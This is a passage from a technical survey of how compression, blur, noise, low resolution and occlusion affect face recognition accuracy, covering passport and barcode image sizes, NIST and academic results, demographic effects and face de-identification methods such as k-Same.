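| File size (bytes) | Best inter-eye distance (pixels) | Bits per pixel at 96 pixels | Bits per pixel after shrinking |
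|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 43 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 8,000 | 63 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 16,000 | 92 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The number of pixels grows with the square of the inter-eye distance, so an exponent of exactly 0.5 would keep the bits per pixel constant. The fitted exponent is close to 0.5, so the formula is roughly equivalent to shrinking the picture until JPEG has between 0.7 and 0.9 bits for each pixel.

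The fit is an average over six quite different algorithms. NEC's performed about equally well over a wide range of distances, whereas Cognitec's became sensitive to the choice of distance when files were small. When images were shrunk, the most accurate algorithm could match enrolled images of 4,000 bytes without significant loss of accuracy.

### JPEG against JPEG2000

The formula applies only to JPEG. With JPEG2000, pictures with a large inter-eye distance always matched at least as well as smaller ones at the same file size, so Quinn and Grother advise against shrinking them. They suggest that JPEG2000 compression already has much the same effect as shrinking, because both remove fine detail first.

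At 96 pixels between the eyes, four of the six algorithms made fewer errors with JPEG when files were large and fewer with JPEG2000 when they were small. For the other two, JPEG2000 was at least as good at every file size. Most people had expected JPEG2000, the newer format, to be better at every size. JPEG's advantage on large files was at most about one percentage point of FNMR and may not be statistically significant, but JPEG performed very poorly below 8,000 bytes. Quinn and Grother recommended JPEG above 24,000 bytes and JPEG2000 below 8,000.

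Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the measure of image damage that the Zagreb group had used, would not have predicted this, because JPEG2000 had the higher PSNR at every file size. JPEG's PSNR levelled off at around 38 decibels as file size increased, probably because of the way JPEG rounds colours. Quinn and Grother concluded that PSNR is a poor guide to recognition accuracy because it does not reflect which features an algorithm extracts. They measured PSNR on images with 48 pixels between the eyes but compared the formats' accuracy on images with 96, so the two results do not come from the same pictures. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because PSNR gives an error in the background the same weight as one at the corner of an eye.

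Converting images to greyscale never harmed accuracy, and it improved accuracy for all six algorithms on JPEGs below 8,000 bytes. NEC's algorithm could use greyscale JPEGs of only 2,000 bytes, with 32 pixels between the eyes, though its FNMR was slightly higher. Greyscale brought no significant benefit with JPEG2000.

### A face in 960 bytes

A passport chip can hold files of this size, but a printed barcode cannot. A QR code costs almost nothing to print and can carry a photograph and a digital signature that proves who issued it. The signature, the holder's details and the error correction leave about one kilobyte for the face. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* (2026) reports that an ISO committee is drafting a standard for such images, ISO/IEC 59794-5, and that the UN refugee agency plans to put face biometrics on printed credentials.

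Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025), in *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, tested whether a one-kilobyte image is enough for face recognition. They used mugshots of 465,352 adults in the United States, with one enrolled image for each. They cropped each picture to the face, shrank it to between 64 and 160 pixels wide, and compressed it to 600, 800, 960, 1,040 or 1,200 bytes. They used six compressors: JPEG, JPEG-LI (a newer JPEG encoder), JPEG2000, and three formats derived from video compression (HEIC, AVIF and WebP). Algorithms from Dermalog, Idemia, ROC and Tech5 compared the compressed images with unaltered mugshots, in 1.25 million mated and 93 million non-mated comparisons.

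At these sizes a compressor often cannot produce a file, and an ordinary FNMR leaves those cases out. Grother and colleagues therefore also calculated a false reject rate, which is the figure that matters to an agency issuing cards. It counts every mated comparison that should have taken place and treats a missing image as a rejection. If a compressor fails on 20% of the enrolled images and the system wrongly rejects 1% of the remaining comparisons, the FNMR is 1% but the false reject rate is 20.8%.

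At 960 bytes, error rates with the newer formats were close to those for the original photographs. At 800 bytes they were detectably higher, and at 600 higher still for every compressor and every width. WebP gave the fewest errors overall, followed by AVIF, HEIC and JPEG2000. The two JPEG encoders either could not reach the target size or lost too much accuracy, and Grother and colleagues advise against using them. Preliminary slides by Grother (2025), *Storage of Interoperable Face Imagery on 2D Bar Codes*, compare JPEG with HEIC for pictures 64 pixels wide at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. JPEG had a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2.5% at 960 bytes, while HEIC's rate did not rise to that level until the pictures were compressed to 600 bytes.

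Small image widths worked best. Grother and colleagues suggest 64 pixels, which leaves 19 to 27 pixels between the eyes, whereas NIST recommended 96 in 2011. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the 2011 formula gives about 20 pixels between the eyes for a 960-byte file. However, that file size is well outside the range of the formula's data, which also came from a different format and a looser crop. A colour image of 64 × 70 pixels stored in 960 bytes has 1.7 bits per pixel. This is a compression ratio of only 14:1, because cropping and shrinking have already removed most of the data.

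The shrinking has to include some blurring. Keeping only every eighth pixel turns fine texture into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing, and these patterns take up bytes in the compressed file.

Compression lowered the mated scores even where accuracy stayed close to normal. The error rate hardly changed in those cases because most scores were still above the threshold. Grother and colleagues measured the drop with the earth mover's distance, which is the area between the cumulative curves of the scores before and after compression. If every score falls by 0.10, the distance is 0.10. They could measure damage this way at sizes where the FNMR showed almost none. Poor lighting or a turned head at the checkpoint lowers the scores further, and a compressed enrolled image leaves less margin above the threshold for that drop. The probes in this trial were mugshots, mostly frontal and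 taken under supervision, so they did not test that margin much.

Results from the vendor Innovatrics, reported by Biometric Update, are less encouraging. At an FMR of one in a million, one of its algorithms had an FNMR of 0.28% on uncompressed visa photographs and up to 1.2% on compressed ones, depending on the format. On photographs from ID cards, compression raised the FNMR from 1.66% to as much as 3.61%. These are internal figures at a stricter threshold, but a rise of up to fourfold on visa photographs is hard to call near-normal.

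The main evidence for file sizes between those used for barcodes and passport chips is a 2023 study by Schlett and colleagues, *Effect of Lossy Compression Algorithms on Face Image Quality and Recognition*, which covered files from 5 down to 2.2 kilobytes. JPEG XL, which Grother and colleagues lacked the staff time to test, did better than JPEG and JPEG2000. JPEG again failed at the smallest sizes.

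*Standardized Interoperable Faces on 2D Bar Codes* (Grother, 2025) announced a follow-up NIST benchmark, FRTE Compact, for the third quarter of that year. Developers would submit their own face compressors to test whether these could beat the open formats by a wide margin. No published results had turned up by December 2026.

### Do smaller files cause false matches?

In Quinn and Grother's tests, smaller files raised the FNMR at a fixed threshold but never raised the FMR. This is probably because losing detail in one of two photographs generally lowers their similarity score, whether or not they show the same person, so the few non-mated scores above the threshold tend to fall too.

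This need not happen, because, as Grother and colleagues point out, two strangers' faces can score higher if an algorithm treats them as more alike once they lose distinguishing detail. The 2011 result also came from fairly few people and now-obsolete algorithms, so it needed checking.

Grother and colleagues fixed each algorithm's threshold at an FMR of about 0.01%, ten times stricter than in 2011. The FMR with compressed images was still at or below the rate with the originals for every algorithm, compressor, width and file size, and in some cases it fell to about a tenth of that rate. With 93 million non-mated comparisons, an FMR of 0.01% means roughly 9,300 false matches for each algorithm, so a rise of even a few per cent would have been visible. The team measured the FNMR at stricter thresholds, so the two reported rates do not describe a single setting of the system. False matches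 would be rarer still at those thresholds.

Grother and colleagues' conclusion that compact images have no security downside is too broad. The trial did not cover manipulated images. It also left out comparisons between two degraded images, which Shi and Jain had found to be riskier. Heavy compression also destroys the traces that software uses to detect a morph, so Grother and colleagues want issuers to take the photograph under supervision or check it before compressing it.

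### Learned codecs and the 1,024-byte test

JPEG, WebP and the other formats in the NIST trial use hand-designed transforms. A learned codec uses neural networks instead. One network turns the picture into a small set of numbers, which the codec rounds and stores, and another rebuilds the picture from them. Training on many photographs adjusts both networks to give the best picture for a given number of bits. JPEG AI is a recent international standard for learned codecs.

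In 2022 Bousnina and colleagues compared three learned codecs with JPEG, JPEG2000 and JPEG XL, using ArcFace to recognise the faces. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (Andreas, Schlett and Busch, 2026) summarises the results: at the same compression rate, the learned codecs gave slightly better pictures and better recognition. Compression occasionally improved accuracy, which Bousnina and colleagues attributed to the removal of noise, much as researchers had in the 2000s.

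Andreas and colleagues then tested JPEG AI and six conventional formats at a limit of 1,024 bytes, using the ColorFERET collection and a recent version of AdaFace. For each format they tried different encoder settings and resolutions, colour and greyscale, and ways of simplifying the picture, such as blurring everything outside the eyes, nose and mouth. There were so many combinations that they first compared them on only ten photographs, judging each by how similar the compressed face remained to the original. They then applied the three best combinations for each format, in colour and in greyscale, to 2,638 frontal photographs and kept the one with the fewest recognition errors.

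They ran two tests. One compared the compressed images with all 11,128 photographs in the collection, including profiles, at an FMR of 0.01%. The other used only frontal photographs, like those from an automated border gate, at an FMR of 0.0001%. These are the false non-matches in each:

| Format | All poses (of 39,857 mated comparisons) | Frontal only (of 6,968) | Threshold, frontal test |
|---|---|---|---|
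| No compression | 4 | 32 | 0.586 |
| JPEG AI | 6 | 5 | 0.517 |
| AVIF | 6 | 20 | 0.524 |
| WebP | 6 | 29 | 0.533 |
| JPEG | 34 | 22 | 0.517 |
| HEIF (the HEIC format) | 11 | 49 | 0.524 |
| JPEG2000 | 10 | 51 | 0.496 |
| JPEG XL | 7 | 56 | 0.504 |

These results are good evidence that a kilobyte is enough for a usable face image. The worst FNMR in the table is 0.8%. The European border agency Frontex accepts up to 5%, although at a much looser FMR of 0.1%. The results are much less convincing as evidence that compression improved recognition, although JPEG AI images produced 5 errors and the original photographs produced 32.

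### Five errors against 32

McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001 for 5 errors against 32, even if the two sets of errors have no comparison in common. But the test takes the thresholds as given, and Andreas and colleagues reset the threshold for every format. It was 0.586 for the original photographs and 0.517 for JPEG AI. Compression lowered the mated scores on average, so the gain came from the lower threshold, not from photographs of the same person becoming more alike. At a gate that stayed at 0.586, JPEG AI images would probably have caused more rejections than they did at 0.517, and the results don't show that they would have caused fewer than the originals.

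Someone who reads only barcodes could reasonably set a separate threshold for them if that threshold were reliable. But each frontal threshold is based on only eight false matches, and even that number overstates the evidence, because the 2,638 × 2,638 comparisons count every pair of photographs twice, once with each photograph as the enrolled one. Without compression, the order doesn't affect the score, so the eight false matches for the originals are four pairs of photographs, and the 32 errors are 16 pairs.

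Four false matches are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A count of four would not be surprising if the true average were anywhere between about one and ten, so the real FMR at a threshold of 0.586 could be a quarter of the intended value or two and a half times as high. A few lookalikes, relatives or wrongly labelled photographs would be enough to raise the threshold. If compression happened to lower the scores of those pairs, the threshold would drop and dozens more genuine comparisons would pass.

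The gain does not appear in the other test, whose thresholds are much more reliable because each is based on 2,932 false matches. There were six errors with JPEG AI images and four with the original photographs. Those counts are too small to show that compression did harm either, and the JPEG AI settings differed between the tests. But if compression had really improved the templates, some sign of it should have appeared here.

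The baseline is also a problem, because Andreas and colleagues compared the winning greyscale JPEG AI images with greyscale probes, whereas the 32 errors come from colour photographs. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of compression from that of removing the colour. An earlier version of the study, *Optimizing Lossy Image Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* by Andreas, Schlett and Busch, included uncompressed greyscale images, but only in the test with all poses. Removing the colour raised the FNMR in that test from 0.010% to 0.050%, or from 4 errors to 20. Nobody has reported its effect in the frontal test. The earlier version recommended AVIF, and the later preference for JPEG AI is based mainly on the frontal result.

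Choosing the best settings on the same photographs used for the final score also inflates that score somewhat, because the best of several noisy results would usually be worse on new photographs.

Andreas and colleagues attribute the gain to noise removal, but JPEG2000 also smooths strongly and its errors rose from 32 to 51, which suggests that noise removal is not the main cause. They also observed that the highest non-mated scores fell under compression while most barely moved, which agrees with the lower false match rates in the NIST trial. Compression may separate lookalikes more than it harms genuine matches. Repeating the comparison at a fixed FMR on a dataset the size of NIST's mugshot collection, with a greyscale baseline, would test this.

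### Does compression harm some groups more?

Neither NIST report breaks its compression results down by race, sex or age, and Andreas and colleagues don't either. An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. If compression raises the overall FNMR from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the whole increase falls on a group making up a tenth of the population, that group's rate rises from 0.3% to 1.3% while everyone else's stays at 0.3%.

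A fixed file size may affect some people more than others, because every picture gets the same number of bytes but some need more. Grother and colleagues found that hair, beards, textured clothing and sharp edges near the face leave fewer bytes for the face itself. They advise photographers to ask people to remove glasses, hats and scarves where possible, but not everyone who covers their hair can do this. Underexposed photographs have little contrast in the face even before compression, and cameras underexpose dark skin more often than light skin.

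Two studies have looked at whether compression affects racial groups differently. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lossy Image Compression Affect Racial Bias within Face Recognition?*, found that JPEG harmed recognition more for some groups, including people with darker skin, and that preserving the colour detail JPEG normally discards helped those groups. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, found racial bias in all nine learned codecs they examined. Compression degraded facial features typical of some groups more than those of others, and training on a racially balanced set of faces reduced the bias without removing it. They examined the decoded faces rather than recognition errors, so their result does not show how many more people a gate would reject.

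The evidence suggests that heavy compression has an unequal effect, but the size of that effect at 960 bytes with WebP or AVIF is unknown. NIST has the mugshots to measure it, and it would be strange to leave this out of a standard meant for refugees' documents.

### What human reviewers lose

When a system rejects someone, the person usually tries again, and after two or three failed attempts an officer compares them with the stored photograph. The officer has to decide whether this is the rightful holder in bad light or an impostor. The software's low false match rate no longer offers protection at this stage, so an impostor may get through if the officer cannot tell from the picture.

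Compression makes this harder in two ways. First, it sends more rightful holders to the officer, up to 120 in every 10,000 instead of 28, based on the Innovatrics figures for visa photographs. An impostor then arrives among up to four times as many honest people, and an officer who has just cleared many of them may be readier to clear the next person. Second, compression degrades the picture. Grother and colleagues note that people, including trained staff, are already poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and that blurred skin and lost detail give them less to compare.

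Compression artifacts may be more dangerous than missing detail. In one example from the NIST report, a face image compressed to 960 bytes and enlarged on a screen acquired a dark dot on the lower eyelid. A reviewer could mistake the dot for a mole and reject the rightful holder.

No one seems to have tested how small a face image can be for human reviewers. Quinn and Grother looked at JPEG files of 4,000 bytes and JPEG2000 files of 3,000 bytes and judged them unsuitable for human analysis, but they did not test reviewers. In May 2025, Grother called a width of 96 pixels a good compromise. Four months later, the full report suggested 64 pixels because the algorithms did better at that width, but it states that nobody has studied whether 64 pixels is ideal for people.

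Andreas and colleagues think that JPEG AI may help here, because it works at higher resolution and faces compressed with it look well preserved, but I am cautious about that.

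## Blur, noise, low resolution and obscured faces

A photograph can lack fine detail even before it is compressed, because the face was out of focus, moving or too far from the camera. The first deep networks handled this loss of detail much worse than JPEG compression. Good networks now find the right person for roughly three-quarters of faces averaging only 20 × 16 pixels, mostly because the networks are larger and were trained on more photographs. In a 2026 test, repairing the picture before comparing it made recognition considerably worse.

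### What each operation does to a picture

A whole picture, like a single JPEG block, can be written as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of waves per pixel. A filter strengthens or weakens patterns according to their frequency. Blur and compression both act as low-pass filters, which mainly remove the fine patterns.

Gaussian blur, the kind that most experiments use, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour x columns and y rows away gets the weight

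G(x,y) = (1 / 2πσ²) exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

where σ, measured in pixels, sets the width of the blur. A pattern that repeats every p pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/p²) of its strength:

| Blur | Repeats every 4 pixels | Every 8 | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 29% | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| σ = 2 | 0.7% | 29% | 73% | 93% |
| σ = 5 | 0% | 0.04% | 15% | 62% |

A sharpening filter amplifies the patterns that blur has weakened, but it can't recover those that are too faint, because image files store brightness as whole numbers. A blur with σ = 5 reduces a pattern 100 levels strong that repeats every 8 pixels to 0.04 of a level, which rounding removes. The same σ also degrades a small face more than a large one, so blur levels from different studies are comparable only if the faces are the same size.

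Real blur is rarely Gaussian. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) imitate poor focus by averaging pixels over a disc, a moving subject by averaging along a line, and a shaking camera by averaging along a wandering path. Blur from straight-line motion acts only along the direction of movement, so a sideways movement of 8 pixels erases vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels but leaves horizontal stripes unchanged.

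Downsampling reduces the number of pixels in a picture. A picture shrunk by a factor of n cannot preserve patterns that repeated more often than once every 2n pixels in the original. Enlarging it again restores the number of pixels but not the lost detail.

Noise adds random errors to the pixels of a picture. These errors contain all frequencies in equal measure, while a face is strongest in the coarse patterns, so noise hides fine detail first. Averaging over a block of 8 × 8 pixels reduces errors with a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels to about 6. Changing the contrast multiplies all the patterns by the same number, which software can undo unless some pixels reach pure black or white. If someone makes a picture three times as bright, everything above level 85 turns white and cannot be recovered.

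### Eigenfaces on noisy and pixelated faces

Some of the early research on degraded faces aimed to make recognition fail. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) tested ways of hiding the faces in surveillance video. Their Carnegie Mellon report, *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, preceded a 2005 journal article of the same name. They used eigenfaces on FERET portraits of 99 × 134 pixels, usually 200 at a time, so a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

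One study pixelated faces by replacing each square block with its average brightness, using blocks 15, 20 or 30 pixels across. The largest blocks leave about 20 grey values for the whole face. The study reports that the software still picked the right person 99% of the time.

They also replaced randomly chosen pixels with random values. When they searched a gallery of clean faces with noisy probes, the software recognised 23% of the faces with 6,000 of the 13,266 pixels replaced, and 1% with 9,000 replaced. When they searched a gallery of noisy faces with clean probes, it recognised 70% with 9,000 replaced. They had expected noise to do less harm in this second arrangement because it would be spread across many of the learned patterns. Their conclusion that noise matters little until about three-quarters of the pixels have changed fits only the tests with noisy galleries.

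All these figures come from comparing an altered photograph with its own original. Newton and colleagues chose this design so that any failure would be due to the alteration and not to a change of expression. Eigenfaces recognised every unaltered face in this set-up, but only a little over 70% when the two photographs were taken minutes apart. Twenty grey values are easily enough to tell 200 photographs apart when the gallery contains the same photographs. So although the 99% is good evidence that pixelation leaves identifying information behind, it is a poor guide to how often software would name a stranger on television.

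With real cameras, a small face also causes problems before the template stage. Boom, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2010), in *Subspace-Based Holistic Registration for Low-Resolution Facial Images*, proposed aligning the face as a whole because aligning by landmarks works poorly at low resolution. Dutta, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2012), in *The Impact of Image Quality on the Performance of Face Recognition*, found that the difference in pose between two photographs determined how much noise, motion blur and low resolution affected the result. A study of frontal portraits may therefore underestimate the effect of blur on a face photographed from the side.

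### The first tests of deep networks

Two studies from 2016 and 2017 tested deep networks on photographs altered in these ways. Both used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, and altered only one photograph in each comparison.

In *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) tested three networks by searching a gallery of 4,249 people with 3,143 probe images. On clean photographs, GoogLeNet ranked the right person first 77% of the time, VGG-Face 70% and AlexNet 52%. Accuracy dropped steeply as blur increased from σ = 1 to σ = 5. With Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 50 levels, accuracy was below 6%.

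GoogLeNet's similarity score for one example face barely changed when noise with a standard deviation of 10 was added, going from 0.78 to 0.77, but it fell to 0.57 at 20 and 0.18 at 50. Karahan and colleagues remark that people can still easily recognise the face at 50. Averaging out the noise leaves the coarse structure of the face, which helps explain why people can recognise it, but the networks had evidently not learned to ignore the noise.

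Adding up to 100 levels to the red, green or blue values reduced accuracy only slightly, as did shifting the colour balance. Darkening did less harm than the researchers expected from looking at the pictures, but brightening did more, probably because it turns pixels pure white.

In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition*, Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) trained four networks on the same 1.8 million photographs and tested verification on 6,000 image pairs. Accuracy fell rapidly with noise and with blur of σ = 2 or more. It stayed well above 90% with more than 60% of the contrast removed, and most of the networks lost negligible accuracy on greyscale pictures.

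JPEG compression made almost no difference until the lowest quality setting, at which every 8 × 8 block becomes one flat colour. Accuracy then fell to about the level for a blur of σ = 5. This agrees with the table above, because flat blocks 8 pixels wide cannot hold a pattern that repeats more often than every 16 pixels, and a blur of σ = 5 leaves only 15% of a pattern of that size. Whether compression or blur had removed the detail made little difference to the networks' accuracy. Ordinary JPEG settings had less effect than ordinary blur because they remove far less detail.

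LFW's rules require a separate threshold for each of the test's ten parts. If Grm and colleagues chose these thresholds using altered pairs, as the rules imply, a face recognition gate that kept its usual threshold would turn away more people than their curves suggest.

Karahan and colleagues thought that blur harmed the networks so much because they relied on fine texture. Vasiljevic and colleagues used photographs of objects to test a related explanation, that the networks had been trained on almost no blurred pictures. A network trained on sharp photographs had the right answer among its top five for 91% of sharp pictures and 61% of strongly defocused ones. After three further rounds of training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures, accuracy on the defocused pictures rose to 87%, while accuracy on the sharp ones barely changed. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the training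 and not to missing information. However, training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on pictures blurred by sideways motion.

### Covered eyes and covered mouths

Karahan and colleagues also painted black shapes over parts of the probes. These are the rank-one rates:

| Part covered | VGG-Face | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 51.8% | 77.1% |
| Everything below the nose | 41.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
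| Mouth | 37.0% | 22.0% | 54.7% |
| Nose | 20.7% | 20.3% | 35.6% |
| Eyes, as by sunglasses | 25.9% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 6.3% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

The region around the eyes matters most, as Grm and colleagues also found. However, these figures reflect the effect of the black shape as well as the loss of what it covers. VGG-Face did better with everything below the nose blacked out than with a rectangle over the mouth alone, although the rectangle hides less. A black rectangle in the middle of a face is a strong pattern, and the network has no means of separating it from the face. Real masks and glasses may reduce accuracy more or less than these shapes do, and networks trained on covered faces should do better.

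The results in the table are encouraging for someone who wants to avoid recognition, but they don't help an impostor, who cannot choose which wrong person the system ranks first.

### When both photographs are bad

All these tests compared a degraded photograph with a good one. Carneiro and Vidal (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of image degradation on Deep Learning models in face recognition systems*, also compared pairs in which both photographs were degraded. They combined three face detectors with eight recognition networks and applied 14 alterations, some of them in sequence, at six strengths.

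With one good photograph, the results resembled those of 2016 and 2017. JPEG compression, darkening and brightening did the least harm. Blurring the image, then darkening, shrinking and JPEG-compressing it, did the most. This sequence is roughly what happens to the image of a distant person's face when it is filmed at night and sent over a network.

When both photographs were degraded, accuracy on mated pairs first fell, as expected, but then rose to 100%. At the same point, accuracy on non-mated pairs dropped to zero, because most of the systems had begun to accept every pair. Shi and Jain had seen similarity scores for badly degraded photographs of different people rise towards 1, and here the same effect changed the systems' decisions.

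Carneiro works at a police forensic institute, and the two researchers worry that an examiner might compare two poor pictures and take the system's "match" as support for a suspicion. The danger is greater in investigations where both pictures come from social media or street cameras than at a border, where the passport photograph is usually decent. A quality check could catch the worst pictures, though the turning point differs for each system and each alteration.

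Their finding that VGG-Face was the most robust network is less certain because they judged the systems mainly by the share of mated pairs accepted. A system with a loose threshold does well on that measure.

### Faces 20 pixels across in 2026

Artificially blurred portraits are a convenient substitute for surveillance pictures, but researchers now also have collections of faces that were small to begin with. The best known is TinyFace, which contains 169,403 images of 5,139 people, with an average size of 20 × 16 pixels, according to Kim and colleagues. For comparison, NIST once recommended 96 pixels between the eyes.

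*Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (Dilaver and Riggan, 2026) reports about 76% rank-one accuracy on TinyFace, with a gallery of some 157,000 images. In 2016, GoogLeNet reached 77% on clean web photographs with a gallery of 4,249. The two tests differ in many ways, and Dilaver and Riggan trained on other TinyFace pictures, but the progress is clearly large. A current network recognises a face the size of a small icon about as often as a good 2016 network recognised one in a normal photograph, and it does so with a gallery 37 times as large.

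One face recognition system keeps a large network fixed and adds small modules trained on low-quality images. Training on such images usually makes a network less accurate on good ones. To prevent this, another program rates each image's quality q between 0 and 1 and multiplies the modules' contribution by 1 − q, so they have little effect on sharp portraits. Accuracy on the LFW benchmark stays at about 99.8%.

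The special treatment accounts for only a small part of the progress. Dilaver and Riggan list earlier published results of about 73% to 76%. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap research institute obtained 71.1% from a network that had no training on low-resolution faces. They aligned the small face, enlarged it and fed it in. A compact network for phones and cameras, trained on fewer photographs, reached 59.7% in the same way. The compact models in *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reached 46% to 50%, though results from different laboratories depend heavily on how they aligned the faces. Changing the aligner raised the compact Idiap network from 54.5% to 59.7%, so the difficulty that Boom and colleagues described in 2010 remains.

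These systems still fail to recognize most faces from surveillance cameras. On SurvFace, where the gallery pictures are as poor as the probes, Dilaver and Riggan's system ranks the right person first about 20% of the time. When the threshold is set so that a fifth of searches for people who are not enrolled produce a false hit, the system finds only 10% to 11% of enrolled people. When Luevano and colleagues shrank ordinary faces to 14 or 7 pixels, all their networks rejected more than 90% of pairs of images of the same person at a fixed threshold.

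Their study also gives a reason to distrust tests on artificially shrunken faces. They trained copies of the compact network on faces reduced to different sizes and enlarged again. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially degraded photographs. On TinyFace it gave the worst, below even no low-resolution training, while milder training at 56 pixels raised rank-one accuracy from 59.7% to 61.4%. Because the alignment was the same throughout, they attribute the difference to the degradation method, since shrinking a clean portrait does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real camera. The 2016 and 2017 curves have the same weakness.

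### Does training on poor pictures let impostors in?

A network that has learned to overlook missing detail might also overlook real differences between people. Luevano and colleagues report figures that bear on this, although they collected them to study demographic bias. They set each network's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1% on one dataset, then measured the FMR on another, with good photographs:

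| Group | Trained on sharp faces | Trained at 56 pixels | Trained at 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.74% | 1.10% | 1.37% |
| Asian | 0.27% | 0.53% | 0.60% |
| Indian | 0.37% | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| Caucasian | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.00% |

False matches roughly doubled with the 28-pixel training for three of the four groups. The counts are small, since each group has only about 3,000 non-mated pairs. For African faces, false matches rose from 22 to 41. But the pattern is consistent enough that anyone who retrains a system for poor cameras should reset the threshold and check it separately for each group.

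Degrading the probe had the opposite effect, as in NIST's compression tests. With one photograph in each pair reduced to 28 pixels, the network trained on sharp faces made at most about half as many false matches.

### Hiding a face from software

If networks can recognise a face from 20 × 16 pixels, blurring a face on television or in a street photograph may not protect the person in it. Newton and colleagues showed the problem with much weaker software, using three kinds of attack. In the naive attack, the attacker searches a gallery of ordinary photographs for a match to the altered face. In the reverse attack, the attacker searches a gallery of altered faces for a match to an ordinary photograph. In what they called the parrot attack, the attacker applies the same alteration to every photograph in the gallery and retrains the software on the altered faces.

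| Alteration | Recognised, naive attack | Recognised, parrot attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Mask over the eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

A black bar across the face appears to prevent recognition until the attacker adds the same bar to every face in the gallery. The bar then no longer distinguishes the images, and the software compares the parts of the face that remain visible. These tests also matched each photograph with itself, so the 100% recognition rate is an upper limit. They still show that a method's success against unprepared software is little evidence of its safety, since anyone can draw a black bar.

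Gross, Sweeney and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Based Face De-Identification*, also found in extensive experiments that pixelation and blurring protect privacy very poorly and degrade the image.

Later networks have weakened this kind of protection further. Training a network on blurred or tiny faces is effectively a parrot attack, and the work of Vasiljevic, Dilaver and their colleagues shows that it works well. A face pixelated into 20 × 16 blocks holds about as much information as a TinyFace picture of the same size. Coarser blocks give more protection, but Pangelinan and colleagues' system still accepted most enrolled people at 14 × 14 pixels once they had lowered the threshold. Lowering it also produced false matches, which would be a serious drawback for the police but a minor one for somebody who already knows that the blurred person is one of ten colleagues.

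### An average of k faces

Newton and colleagues wanted a method whose protection would not depend on the attacker's software. Blacking out the face achieves this but leaves nothing to see. Their alternative, k-Same, gives each person a face that belongs equally to k people. It needs a set of photographs in which everyone appears exactly once, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a face, and find the k faces in the set that are most similar to it, counting the face itself.
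2. Average these k faces, pixel by pixel or in eigenface coordinates.
3. Replace all k of them with copies of the average.
4. Remove them from the set and start again with the rest. If fewer than 2k faces remain, they form the last group.

The k published copies are identical, so any software will match them all to the same person, and that match is correct for at most one of them. The chance of identifying the right person from a published face is therefore at most 1/k, or 10% with k = 10. This limit doesn't depend on how the software works, so it applies to today's networks as well as eigenfaces.

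In tests with 805 faces, the recognition rate stayed below 1/k for all three attacks. It was close to that limit at k = 2 and 63% to 81% below the limit at k = 100. Increasing k gives more protection and makes the face blander.

The guarantee limits how well software can name a person, but it doesn't stop software from finding the group of k. With k = 2, the published face is in effect a morph, and a system might well accept it as either of the two people. The proof also requires that each person appear only once. Suppose two videos show the same woman, and k-Same groups her with nine people in the first and nine new people in the second. An attacker who works out both groups will find that she is the only person in both. Clothes or a familiar front door elsewhere in the picture can still identify her too.

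Later researchers kept the k-Same principle but produced better images. *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification* (Gross, Airoldi and colleagues, 2005) proposed k-Same-Select, a variant meant to preserve more of the data's usefulness. *k-Same-Net* replaces the average with a generative neural network, which blends the features of several people into an artificial face. Its formal guarantee applies to a closed set of identities. Neural networks have undermined blurring and pixelation but made the k-Same approach more usable, because a convincing artificial face is less distracting than a ghostly average.

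### Why a restored face can be the wrong face

Restoration software turns a small or blurred face into a sharp one. Simple sharpening is limited because it amplifies noise and rounding errors as much as the image itself. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a filter that undoes a blur of σ = 5 must multiply patterns that repeat every 16 pixels by about 7, and those that repeat every 8 pixels by more than 2,000.

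AI restoration avoids this by adding new detail. The software has learned from many pairs of sharp and degraded faces what detail usually belongs in such a place. Reducing a face from 112 × 112 to 14 × 14 pixels turns 12,544 brightness values into 196, and a huge number of different sharp faces would produce the same 196. Mathematicians call the problem of recovering the original face ill-posed, and Dilaver and Riggan explain that this is why restoration has difficulty preserving identity.

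If two people's faces look the same after shrinking, the software receives the same picture for both. It must then return the same restored face for both, and that face is wrong for at least one of them. More training cannot change this. Everything in the result comes either from the degraded picture or from the faces of other people, so realistic eyelashes may have nothing to do with the person photographed.

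Restoration could still help recognition in a roundabout way. A network trained on sharp faces might make better use of the information in a poor picture if it came in a familiar form. Luevano and colleagues tested this on TinyFace. Their restoration network enlarged faces from 32 to 112 pixels, and its training penalised changes of identity as well as errors in brightness:

loss = |restored − original| + λ (1 − cos(template of restored, template of original))

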